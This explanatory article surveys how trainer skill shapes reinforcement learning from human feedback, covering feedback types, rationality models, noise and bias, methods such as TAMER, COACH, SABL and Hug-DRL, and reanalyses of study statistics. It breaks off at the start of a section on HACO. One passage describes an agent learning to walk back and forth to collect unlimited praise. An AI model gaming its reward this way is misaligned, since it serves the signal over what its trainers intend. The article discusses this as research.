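# How trainer expertise changes what an agent learns from human feedback

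## What makes a trainer an expert?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people's judgments and actions guide a system as it learns. The system, called an agent, observes a situation and chooses an action, which leads to a new situation. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer defines a reward, a number such as the score in a game, and the agent gradually changes its policy to collect more of it. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or keeping a kitchen in order, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, but most people can recognise a good result. Engineers therefore bring in a person, called the trainer. Researchers also use the terms teacher, demonstrator, operator or annotator, depending on the job.

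Whether a more expert trainer produces a better agent depends on what the trainer is expert at and on the kind of feedback the agent learns from.

### Four ways to teach a robot to fold shirts

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts the kinds of feedback found in 141 papers. One of its running examples is a household robot that has to learn its new owners' habits. Suppose one habit is a particular way of folding shirts.

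With evaluative feedback, the owner watches the robot fold and then praises, criticises or scores it, say with a thumbs-up or a mark from 1 to 5. The software ties the mark to a stretch of behaviour (one movement, one shirt, a whole basket) and adjusts the policy to make highly marked behaviour more likely. A low mark doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. The software can also tie the mark to the wrong movement because, as Metz and colleagues point out, a person may rate a whole episode while reacting to one striking moment in it.

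An intervention supplies the missing hint. The owner sees a sleeve bunching up, takes over the controls, straightens the sleeve and lets go. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, built such a scheme for a simulated car. Turning the steering wheel by more than 5 degrees gave the human full control, and 0.2 seconds without movement of the wheel gave it back. The software stored what the human did in each situation, and training then minimised

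−Q(s, a) + ω · (a − μ(s))²

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of action a in situation s, μ(s) is the action the policy would choose, and ω is the weight on the human's example. The agent keeps seeking reward, and where a human stepped in, it also moves towards the human's action. When this is applied to shirts, the robot gets better actions only at the points where it was failing. According to *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on a method for training robot arms, the quality and coverage of the corrections limit what an agent can gain by imitating them.

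For a demonstration, the owner folds a whole shirt with the robot's arms while the software records every situation and action. The simplest way to use the recording is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the owner's action from the situation. But a small copying error takes the robot into a situation slightly unlike any in the recording, where its next guess is worse, and the errors build up. Wu and colleagues add that an imitator can hardly surpass the person it imitates. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the recording to infer what reward the demonstrator was pursuing, then trains the agent on that reward.

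Giving a preference label requires the least from the owner, who watches two recordings of the robot folding and picks the better one. The software uses many such picks to fit a reward model, which assigns each fold a number and tends to give the chosen folds higher ones. The policy then trains on those numbers, so the owner does not have to watch every attempt. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Chatbot developers also use it, with pairs of written answers instead of folds.

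Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be the most consistent of these kinds of feedback and demonstrations to be among the least. Someone comparing chooses between two options, whereas a demonstrator has to choose one sequence of movements from a vast number. They infer this from the literature and did not measure it, but it suggests that a trainer may be good enough for one kind of feedback and not for another.

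### Doing, judging, teaching and knowing the algorithm

A trainer's expertise can mean task skill, which is how well they can do the task, or judging skill, which is how reliably they can tell good performance from bad. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) defines expertise only as judging skill, meaning the ability to assess an agent's behaviour reliably by one's own underlying preferences. Under this definition, a restaurant critic who judges food reliably is an expert even if they cannot cook.

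*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven users of a simple navigation game, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. They compared routes almost perfectly but demonstrated them less well. The gap is partly due to the controls, because the researchers deliberately made the steering slippery. The result is still relevant to robotics, since anyone who operates a robot arm with a joystick has a similar handicap.

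A trainer may also be good at noticing when an agent needs help but less good at correcting it. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on learning from interventions, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. All were familiar with remote control of robots, and many studies would count them as experienced. They tended to step in at a sensible moment, when the robot's progress stalled, but the action they then took was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, as measured by a reference estimate of each action's long-run value.

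Teaching skill, the ability to choose feedback that helps a particular learner, is another separate ability. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) investigated what makes a good teacher for a learning agent.

A trainer can also be an expert in how the learning algorithm works. Metz and colleagues note that some systems may treat an owner's silence as agreement. If a robot folds a shirt collar badly, an owner who knows how the system treats silence will press the thumbs-down button. An owner who doesn't know may just refold the shirt, and the robot will learn that the collar was fine. The engineer who wrote the software has this knowledge but may be bad at folding shirts.

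Published studies use "expert" and similar terms for people with very different mixtures of these abilities. In their driving experiments, Wu and colleagues called subjects "proficient" if they had practised in the simulator for 30 minutes and "qualified" if they held a driving licence. *ProfBench* (2025), a collection of professional tasks for language models, generally required a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities for physics and chemistry, and an MBA plus some years at firms such as McKinsey or Goldman Sachs for business. *ReviewScore* (2025), which deals with misinformed peer reviews, used annotators who qualified by research experience and had 3.93 publications on average. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) used copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of professional experience.

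A degree or a long career is direct evidence of task skill, but only indirect evidence of anything else. *Xpertbench* (2026) comes closer to testing judgment. It required experts to have at least three years of practice, then to pass an examination in their field and a trial annotation reviewed by a senior colleague. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, included knowledge of the algorithm among its criteria. Its experts needed a basic grasp of how developers fine-tune such models, as well as education and professional experience. Most of these people graded text for research and did not train an agent, but a laboratory that hires people to label preferences has to choose among the same criteria.

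Readers often cannot tell which kind of expertise a study's annotators had. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but their training for only 18.7%. When people coded a sample of papers by hand, expertise was one of the details they agreed on less, because the descriptions were often vague.

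### When experts are experts by their own account

The simplest way to find an expert is to ask people whether they are one, but *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) indicates that their answers can be of little use. Hartmann gave 73 people Reddit comments containing the word "they" and asked whether each use was plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or singular, referring to one specific person. Each participant labelled 48 comments, split roughly evenly among the three categories, so random guessing would score about a third.

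| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who declared skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with strong results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

Declared expertise made no visible difference. Hartmann doubts that this is strong evidence about linguistics, and suspects that people did not realize the recruitment platform's label "English language" meant the academic discipline. The result is evidence against using the label as a filter, but leaves open whether real training in linguistics would help.

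The students' lead is suggestive at best. They were chosen for their record in linguistics classes, and they did better even though English was their second language and the crowdworkers' first. But there were only seven of them, and the difference from the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. When Hartmann later screened the students and the self-declared experts for individual performance, 18 of the 41 crowdworkers and only two of the seven students passed.

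### A model of the fallible trainer

Learning methods need some assumption about how often trainers get it wrong. The standard one is the Boltzmann choice model. If A and B are two behaviours and r(A) and r(B) are their true rewards, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

In this model, the rationality parameter β alone represents the trainer's skill. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β·r(A)) simplifies the probability that the trainer picks A to 1 / (1 + exp(−β·gap)), where the gap is r(A) − r(B). For a gap of 1, a trainer with β = 0.5 picks the better option about 62% of the time, and a trainer with β = 3 does so about 95% of the time. At β = 0 the trainer chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 100%.

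| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 73% |
| β = 1 | 52% | 73% | 88% |
| β = 3 | 57% | 95% | nearly 100% |

In the model, even a good trainer is close to guessing when two folds are almost equally neat, while a poor trainer still usually notices a very bad fold. The model is appealing largely because this is a plausible description of human error.

Many methods set β to 1. It is hard to estimate because it enters the formula only as a multiplier of the reward. A trainer with β = 3 facing a reward gap of 1 produces the same labels, on average, as a trainer with β = 1 facing a gap of 3, so we cannot tell from the labels alone whether a trainer is judging small differences carefully or large ones carelessly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to estimate β on a calibration task where the true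 reward is known. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a stated goal and checking how well their feedback served it. They fitted a separate β for each kind of feedback, which allows for a person who judges well but demonstrates badly. β can also vary from one question to the next, as in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's model.

### Noise and bias

Noise is error that averages out over many labels. Suppose 101 trainers with β = 0.5 independently compare two folds that are one unit apart. Each trainer is right 62% of the time, but their majority vote is right about 99% of the time. Similarly, a majority vote among the students and self-declared experts on the pronouns reached 86.2%, well above either group's average.

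When trainers' errors are pure noise, more labels can make up for a lack of skill. *On Training in Imagination* (2026), a mathematical study, includes a case in which no amount of spending can reduce the noise in a label below a certain level. The best policy in that case is to buy many of the cheapest labels available. This reasoning fails if the errors lean in one direction. The study also includes a proof that averaging over more data reduces variance but does not reduce systematic error in the reward.

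A lean that many trainers share is a bias. Suppose the shirt recordings all come from an overhead camera, so that a fold which is flat on top and crumpled underneath looks perfect. If 70% of trainers prefer it to a better fold, a majority of 101 trainers will be wrong almost every time, and hiring more makes a wrong majority even more likely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that errors cancel only if they are both independent and centred on the right answer. The paper suggests that stressful working conditions might push many raters the same way, but offers no new data to support this hypothesis. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the shared push.

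No single β can describe this. Any β above zero makes the better option the more likely choice, and changing its size only alters how strongly trainers favour that option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates systematic error with a famous puzzle. People read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model restricted to β ≥ 0 can do no better with these answers than set β to zero and treat them as random. If β is fixed at a positive value, the model can fit the answers only by giving the wrong option a higher reward.

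Fitting β to real behaviour can still reduce the harm from biases that match no positive β. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with such biases. A fitted β gave better results than the default of 1 when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic. It often did much worse than a method that knew the exact bias.

The distinction between noise and bias matters for expertise because experience may correct one and not the other. Horter and colleagues note that physicians, despite their training, are known to anchor on a first diagnosis and discount later evidence. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, warns that a group of similar experts may agree closely and share a bias, while mixed or crowdsourced groups tend to be noisier. Asking trainers the same question twice, or asking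 several of them, exposes noise but can miss bias. To measure bias, Metz and colleagues recommend comparing the feedback with a reference set whose right answers are already known. Such a set may be hard to get for a task that needed human trainers because nobody could write down the reward.

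## How do people reward and criticise an agent, and does experience change it?

Researchers have long hoped that ordinary owners could train robots by praise and criticism alone, since anyone can press a thumbs-up button. But a press carries very little information, and the programmer has to decide in advance how the software will interpret it. A thumbs-up could measure how good an action was, or it could indicate that the action was the right one, or that it was better than what the robot usually does. Learning methods are built on different interpretations, so they suit different trainers.

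### What the software makes of a thumbs-up

The best-known method for live feedback is TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. The software records each situation, the agent's action and the trainer's response, and fits a model that predicts how the trainer would respond to any action. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted response. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads each response over the actions of the last fraction of a second. A later version, Deep TAMER, uses a neural network as the model so the agent can learn from images.

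TAMER looks only one action ahead, which protects it from learning to repeat a cycle of actions for praise. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up all the reward it expects in future. If an owner praises a robot each time it steps towards the laundry basket but forgets to criticise it for stepping away, the robot can collect unlimited praise by walking back and forth. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that treating human feedback as reward often leads to such cycles.

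A weakness of TAMER is that the amount of praise matters. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid presses to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. The model had learned to predict a larger total reward for staying still, so the single press lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. A trainer who didn't know how TAMER works wouldn't understand why praise had made the robot worse.

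Policy shaping avoids this problem by treating each press as evidence about whether the action was right. The strength of the evidence depends on C, the assumed probability that the trainer's verdict is correct. If an action in a given situation has received Δ more positive presses than negative ones, then

P(action is good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues set C, a measure of how well the trainer judges actions, to 0.7. One positive press then makes the action 70% likely to be good, two make it 84% and three make it 93%. The agent multiplies this probability by the one it has learned for the action through trial and error, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Fixing C at 0.7 gives too little weight to feedback from a better judge. If a trainer is right 90% of the time, one press should count for almost as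 much as three do at C = 0.7.

COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. The technical name for this comparison is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward of an action, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the current policy would choose. An action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a crumpled shirt is worth 2, a slightly crooked fold 5 and a neat fold 8. For a robot that nearly always crumples shirts, a crooked fold has an advantage of about +3 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always folds neatly, the same crooked fold has an advantage of about −3 and deserves criticism. COACH makes the last action more or less likely in proportion to the feedback, and changes nothing when the trainer is silent. The trainer can therefore stop praising a habit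 the robot has already learned.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach their wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. In one of the harder tasks, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow a ball and then using the ball to lure it to a cylinder. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, so the demonstration shows what COACH can do for someone who knows the algorithm, but not how well it would work for a beginner.

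### What people do with a reward button

In the mid-2000s, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested whether people's feedback fits the assumptions of reinforcement learning, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Participants used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, which the instructions described as feedback, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. All but one participant succeeded.

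Many people also used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight of them, fewer than half of the rewards they gave to objects were for the object Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 people praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Sophie had done nothing with the bowl or tray to earn praise, so the praise could only be a suggestion to pick it up. The software, however, credited it to whatever had just happened, such as Sophie turning towards the shelf.

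Rewarding actions in advance is bias rather than noise, as the previous section defines them. It is an error only because of how the software interprets the reward, since a human apprentice would find the same hint useful.

On average, 69.8% of participants' rewards were positive. Most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so good performance cannot explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on criticism because it had no visible effect. Several participants said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback.

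MacGlashan and colleagues found another departure from the textbook, this time among crowdworkers training a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without walking on green squares. The researchers scripted its behaviour. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green, others saw an "alright" dog that avoided it by a detour, and the rest saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

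| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that the others criticised. A method like TAMER, which tries to learn one fixed value for each action, would therefore receive contradictory data even from trainers who never changed how they used the rating scale.

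The results support COACH's general idea better than its exact formula. A dog that takes its usual detour does no better or worse than before, so its advantage is zero, yet people in the "alright" group gave clearly negative ratings. They may have been comparing the dog's route with the ideal one as well as with its past behaviour, or losing patience with a dog that had ignored their criticism twice.

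### When silence means "good" and when it means "bad"

Trainers often give no feedback. Many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so a dog can learn from a missing treat that it probably did the wrong thing. If a trainer only corrects mistakes, silence suggests that the behaviour was right. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, designed an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) that uses the trainer's strategy to interpret missing feedback.

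SABL relies on a simple model of the trainer. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After an action that seems right, they stay silent with probability μ₊, and after one that seems wrong, with probability μ₋. This gives

P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

In the researchers' game, a rat approaches from one edge of the screen and a virtual dog has to run towards that edge to chase it away. At first the software gives each of the four directions a 25% chance of being correct. Suppose the dog runs left, the trainer does nothing, and ε is 0.05. If the trainer mostly rewards (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), silence is about six times as likely after a wrong move as after a correct one, and the chance that left was correct falls to 5%. If the trainer mostly criticises (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), that chance rises to 67%. If the trainer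 is equally likely to respond to correct and wrong moves, silence is uninformative and the chance stays at 25%. Pressing the reward button would raise it to 86% whatever the trainer's strategy.

SABL needs to know the strategy in advance, but a version called I-SABL works it out during training. Some actions soon collect enough praise or criticism for the software to be fairly sure which are right. It can then check whether this trainer tends to go silent after right actions or after wrong ones, and use the answer to interpret silence elsewhere. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

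w₁ · (praises − criticisms) + w₂ · (silences)

The weight w₂ is positive for trainers who are mostly silent after right actions and negative for those who are mostly silent after wrong ones. The software alternates between re-estimating the weights and updating its guess about the right policy until the guess stops changing.

Loftin and colleagues measured the cost of getting the strategy wrong by simulating trainers on a 15-by-15 grid. The figures are the average number of steps before the software identified the behaviour that the trainer had in mind:

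| Simulated trainer | Strategy known | Strategy inferred (I-SABL) | Silence ignored | Silence read the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and criticises | 46.7 | 44.4 | 46.7 | – |
| Mostly rewards | 65 | 68.7 | 152.8 | failed in most runs |
| Mostly criticises | 51.3 | 76.2 | 190.9 | failed in most runs |

Inferring the strategy added little training time, while ignoring silence more than doubled it for the one-sided trainers. These simulated trainers behaved exactly as the model assumes, but interpreting silence also helped in tests with people. In a study that 26 volunteers completed, the virtual dog learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and in 23% with a version of SABL that ignored silence.

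An earlier study, which 71 volunteers completed, showed that treating presses as evidence can help even when the agent ignores silence. The version of SABL that did this reached perfect behaviour in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that averaged feedback as numbers, one of them modelled on TAMER.

Cederborg and colleagues tried telling people what their silence would mean. They showed 26 volunteers videos of the game Pac-Man and asked them to mark moves as correct or bad. With no instructions about silence, people said nothing about 30% of the moves. Half of the volunteers then learned that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that he would take it as disapproval. Both groups rated mirror images of the videos they had already seen. The researchers trained agents on each set of ratings and averaged their scores over 1,000 games of learning:

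| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated expert | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful. This may be because the instructions also asked them to criticise Pac-Man whenever he could have done better, which is a strict standard. The comparison with uninstructed feedback is imperfect because everyone rated without instructions first and may have been tired or bored by the second round.

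The simulated expert did worse than the ordinary volunteers, although it had a strategy that won every time. It had only that one and criticised good moves that belonged to others, whereas the volunteers could approve of several winning strategies.

Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence. The agent did best when it treated silence as approval, even with people who had been using silence to mean "bad". But the moves in the videos came from the researchers' own play and were much better than random. Even without a trainer, marking every move as good worked better than marking every move as bad. The advantage of treating silence as approval may therefore be due more to the moves in the videos than to how people give feedback.

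### Dog trainers and other experienced people

Loftin and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on whether experience changes how people give feedback. They recruited some of their volunteers from two online communities of dog trainers, and asked everyone to rate their own experience on a four-point scale from "None" to "I am an Expert". They then classified each training session by how often the person responded to right and wrong actions. The table compares these sessions with those of paid crowdworkers, whom the researchers did not select for experience with dogs:

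| Strategy | Volunteers | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and criticises | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Mostly rewards | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Mostly criticises | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Mostly silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of dog training were more likely to rely on rewards, and the link was statistically significant. The link looked weaker in the second study, but only four people in that study had no experience, which made comparison difficult. Experience might also explain the gap between volunteers and crowdworkers, but the groups differed in other ways too. For example, crowdworkers earned a bonus if their agent did well, which may have encouraged them to give as much feedback as possible.

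Experience training dogs did not automatically produce a better-trained agent. The version of SABL that ignored silence took longer to learn in the second study than in the first. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the second study's larger share of dog trainers, who gave fewer explicit responses. I-SABL, which interprets silence, recovered some of the information that this version discarded. If this explanation is right, a habit that works well on dogs slowed learning when the algorithm could not interpret it. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing two studies with different participants, without separate results for dog trainers.

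An estimated 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses were wrong, compared with 3.4% in the largest group of crowdworkers. The researchers excluded crowdworkers' sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task, which may have made that group look more accurate than it was. Not all the errors reflect poor judgment, because one participant admitted to pressing the wrong buttons. A better interface might prevent such errors.

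Several things that might have affected people's strategies made no clear difference. Crowdworkers treated an agent drawn as a dog much like one drawn as a robot (p > 0.21), and a snake much like an arrow (p = 0.10). Showing trainers how much the agent had learned, or having the dog cry out when punished, had no significant effect either. Loftin and colleagues conclude that these signals influenced people without dog-training experience, but their test of that pattern gave p = 1, which provides no evidence for it.

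People change how they give feedback as they gain experience within a session. *Learning Something from Nothing*, an earlier report by Loftin, Peng and colleagues on the same experiments, found that about one in six sessions that began with mostly rewards ended with a mixture of rewards and criticism. One participant explained that the dog deserved leniency while it was new to the task. In Sophie's kitchen, many people stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that it made no difference. They also gave more rewards as training went on, because they realised that Sophie was learning from them, but the learning algorithm benefits more from early rewards.

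Thomaz and colleagues asked participants to rate their experience with machine learning from 1 to 7. The average was 3.7, with a wide spread, so they could have compared experts with novices. But they report results only for the whole group, so we cannot tell from the study whether people who understood the algorithm avoided rewarding Sophie in advance.

### Large studies of TAMER, GUIDE and CREW

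Research on TAMER provides little evidence about how technical and non-technical trainers differ. Many studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the people who designed the method. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) is an exception, with 561 trainers recruited from visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. The 209 adults and 352 children, aged 6 to 72, trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario.

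The study showed that TAMER could learn a fairly hard game from members of the public. Visitors who could see how their family or friends were doing gave slightly more feedback than those who could not (p = 0.05). Their agents also scored higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Li and colleagues mention that the effects differed between children and adults but don't give separate scores. Age is also a poor proxy for expertise, since a child may know far more about Mario than an adult does.

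Two studies from a Duke University laboratory examined differences between trainers more closely. In each, 50 participants took six short tests of abilities such as reaction time, predicting movement and mentally rotating shapes. They then trained agents to bowl, find treasure in a maze and catch an opponent at hide-and-seek.

*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) used a version of Deep TAMER. On average, the 15 people with the best test scores trained better agents than the full group of 50, mainly in the treasure hunt. The link between overall test score and the agent's performance was statistically significant in that game (p < 0.01) but not in the other two. With several tests and several games, some links are likely to appear by chance, and the researchers decline to draw a general conclusion.

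*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) collects feedback continuously. The trainer rates the agent by moving the mouse up or down a window, and the software adds this rating to the game's own reward. After ten minutes, a model that has learned to imitate the trainer takes over the rating for another ten. Again, the agents of the 15 trainers with the best test scores did better. The paper gives the correlation between test ranking and agent performance as 7.522 (p = 0.001), but a correlation cannot be greater than 1, so the number must be a mistake and we can't tell from it how strong the link was.

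These tests measure aptitude, not expertise. The GUIDE participants had no prior training in the tasks or knowledge of the algorithms, so none of them had expertise gained through learning. Someone who is good at rotating shapes may be better at judging a route through a maze, but the result doesn't show that practice would help someone who is bad at it.

Part of the advantage may also come from the software. GUIDE uses the same reaction delay for every trainer, 2 seconds in bowling and 1 second in the other games. The researchers chose these values by trying the system themselves. If a participant reacts more slowly, the software attaches their ratings to the wrong moments. In both studies, people with faster reflexes trained better hide-and-seek agents. Measuring each person's delay might narrow the gap even if no one's judgment improved.

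The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate in the two harder games was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of the researchers' improved version of Deep TAMER. GUIDE's agents also received the game's reward, which the Deep TAMER agents did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method interprets feedback.

### Novices against a trained adviser

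*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) compares beginners with a skilled teacher. A simulated robot arm had to sort objects by colour and shape. Before its main training, it received 100 steps of advice, either from one of 11 people with little exposure to artificial intelligence or from an agent that had already learned the task. The advisers suggested which action to take rather than giving praise or criticism.

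Over 300 rounds, robots advised by people collected an average total reward of 590, and robots advised by the trained agent collected 607. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Robots that learned alone collected only 370. One person began by giving wrong advice, but the robot they advised still collected 561.

However, the task was easy for people. It had only four possible actions, and Moreira and colleagues had already explained the solution to the participants, who were new to robots. A short briefing may provide all the expertise that such a simple task requires, and the result is weak evidence about tasks in which the right action is hard to recognise.

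Hardly any studies from 2025 or 2026 compare experienced and inexperienced people who train agents by live praise and criticism. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues came close in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), which asked nine people to watch a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake and describe what they thought it was learning. Five were students with some exposure to reinforcement learning, and four had none. Participants often credited the agent with human-like plans, and some thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. A trainer who believes this might praise moves that only happened to look cautious. The students may have been less prone to such mistakes, but the researchers pooled everyone's answers to keep them anonymous, so the two groups cannot be compared.

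## Does it matter who takes the wheel when an agent learns to drive?

A takeover shows the agent what to do instead, which a reward button can't do, but the example is only as good as the trainer's driving. A beginner may brake too late, swerve off the road while avoiding something else, or grab the wheel when nothing was wrong. Two research teams, one in 2021 and one in 2024, tested how much the trainer's skill matters by having people with more and less practice train simulated cars. Each team concluded that its algorithm makes skill much less important. The 2024 results partly support this conclusion, but the 2021 results suggest the opposite.

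### How Hug-DRL weighs a takeover

Wu and colleagues call their method Hug-DRL, short for human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning. In the formula from the first section, the weight ω sets how strongly the policy moves towards the human's action. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, the published version of the work, point out that engineers using earlier methods set this weight by hand and kept it fixed. A clumsy takeover then pulled on the policy as hard as a skilful one, so these methods usually needed expert trainers, who are scarce and expensive. Hug-DRL calculates the weight separately for every human action:

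ω = λ^k · {max[exp(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_agent)), 1] − 1}

Both Q values are the agent's own current estimates, k is the number of training episodes so far, and λ is a constant slightly below 1. If the human's action is worth 0.5 more than the agent's, the weight starts at about 0.65, because exp(0.5) is about 1.65. If λ is 0.99, λ^100 is about 0.37, so after 100 episodes the same advantage gets a weight of about 0.24. If the human's action is worse than the agent's, the exponential falls below 1, so the maximum replaces it with 1 and the weight is zero.

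| Human's action compared with the agent's | Weight at the start | After 100 episodes | After 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 better | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 better | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 2 better | 6.39 | 2.34 | 0.31 |

The software doesn't require information about who is driving. It gives a novice full credit for happening to brake at the right moment, and it gives an expert no credit for a lapse. Bad takeovers are still somewhat useful because the software updates its Q estimates with the reward that follows them.

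However, the filter relies on the agent's estimates to assess a competent driver's actions, and those estimates are least reliable early in training, when the agent can barely drive and λ^k gives human actions the most weight.

An expert's advice also fades on the same schedule as a novice's. To keep a weight of 0.65 after 100 episodes, the human's advantage would have to double, from 0.5 to about 1. Wu and colleagues justify the fading by arguing that human guidance should be trusted less as the agent matures. But once the agent has caught up with its trainer, the difference in Q already brings the weight to zero, so the extra fading matters only while the human's action still looks better. It may limit the damage if the action isn't better, but if it is, the agent loses useful advice, and the trainers who still have the most to teach lose the most influence.

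### Did practice really make no difference?

The Hug-DRL experiments had forty participants but compared only ten proficient trainers (those with 30 minutes of practice) with ten non-proficient ones. The mean reward during training was −0.21 (standard deviation 0.14) with proficient trainers and −0.48 (standard deviation 0.17) with non-proficient ones. Values closer to zero are better. Wu and colleagues report p = 0.11 for the difference, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and conclude that their method does not require proficient trainers.

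A p-value above the significance threshold is not evidence that two groups are the same. The study may just have low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. With a handful of people per group, even a large difference can easily fail to reach significance.

Here, though, 20 people should have been enough, because the difference is about 1.7 standard deviations. An ordinary comparison of two groups of ten would detect a difference that large about 95% of the time. A t-test on the reported means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.001.

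The choice of test explains the discrepancy. The published p-value comes from a test that ranks all the agents from worst to best and compares the groups' average ranks. The ranking included a third group, agents that had trained without any human. Average ranks can vary more by chance when more agents are ranked, so the same difference between the two human groups is less statistically significant. Comparing only the two human groups, using the same average ranks, gives p ≈ 0.002.

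Agents therefore appear to have collected more reward in training with practised trainers. Hug-DRL may still work with unpractised trainers, but that would not mean practice makes no difference.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The groups also differed in whether people held driving licences and which earlier sessions they had taken part in, so half an hour of practice may not be the whole explanation. Trainers also controlled the car's actions whenever they held the wheel, so part of the difference in training reward may reflect how well they drove rather than how much their agents learned.

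### HACO treats every takeover as correct

Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, compared "professional" and "amateur" trainers in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads with random traffic, broken-down vehicles and traffic cones. The professionals had at least 20 hours of experience in the simulator, and the amateurs had less than one. The professionals also held both Chinese and American "passports" (probably driving licences), while the amateurs held only American ones.

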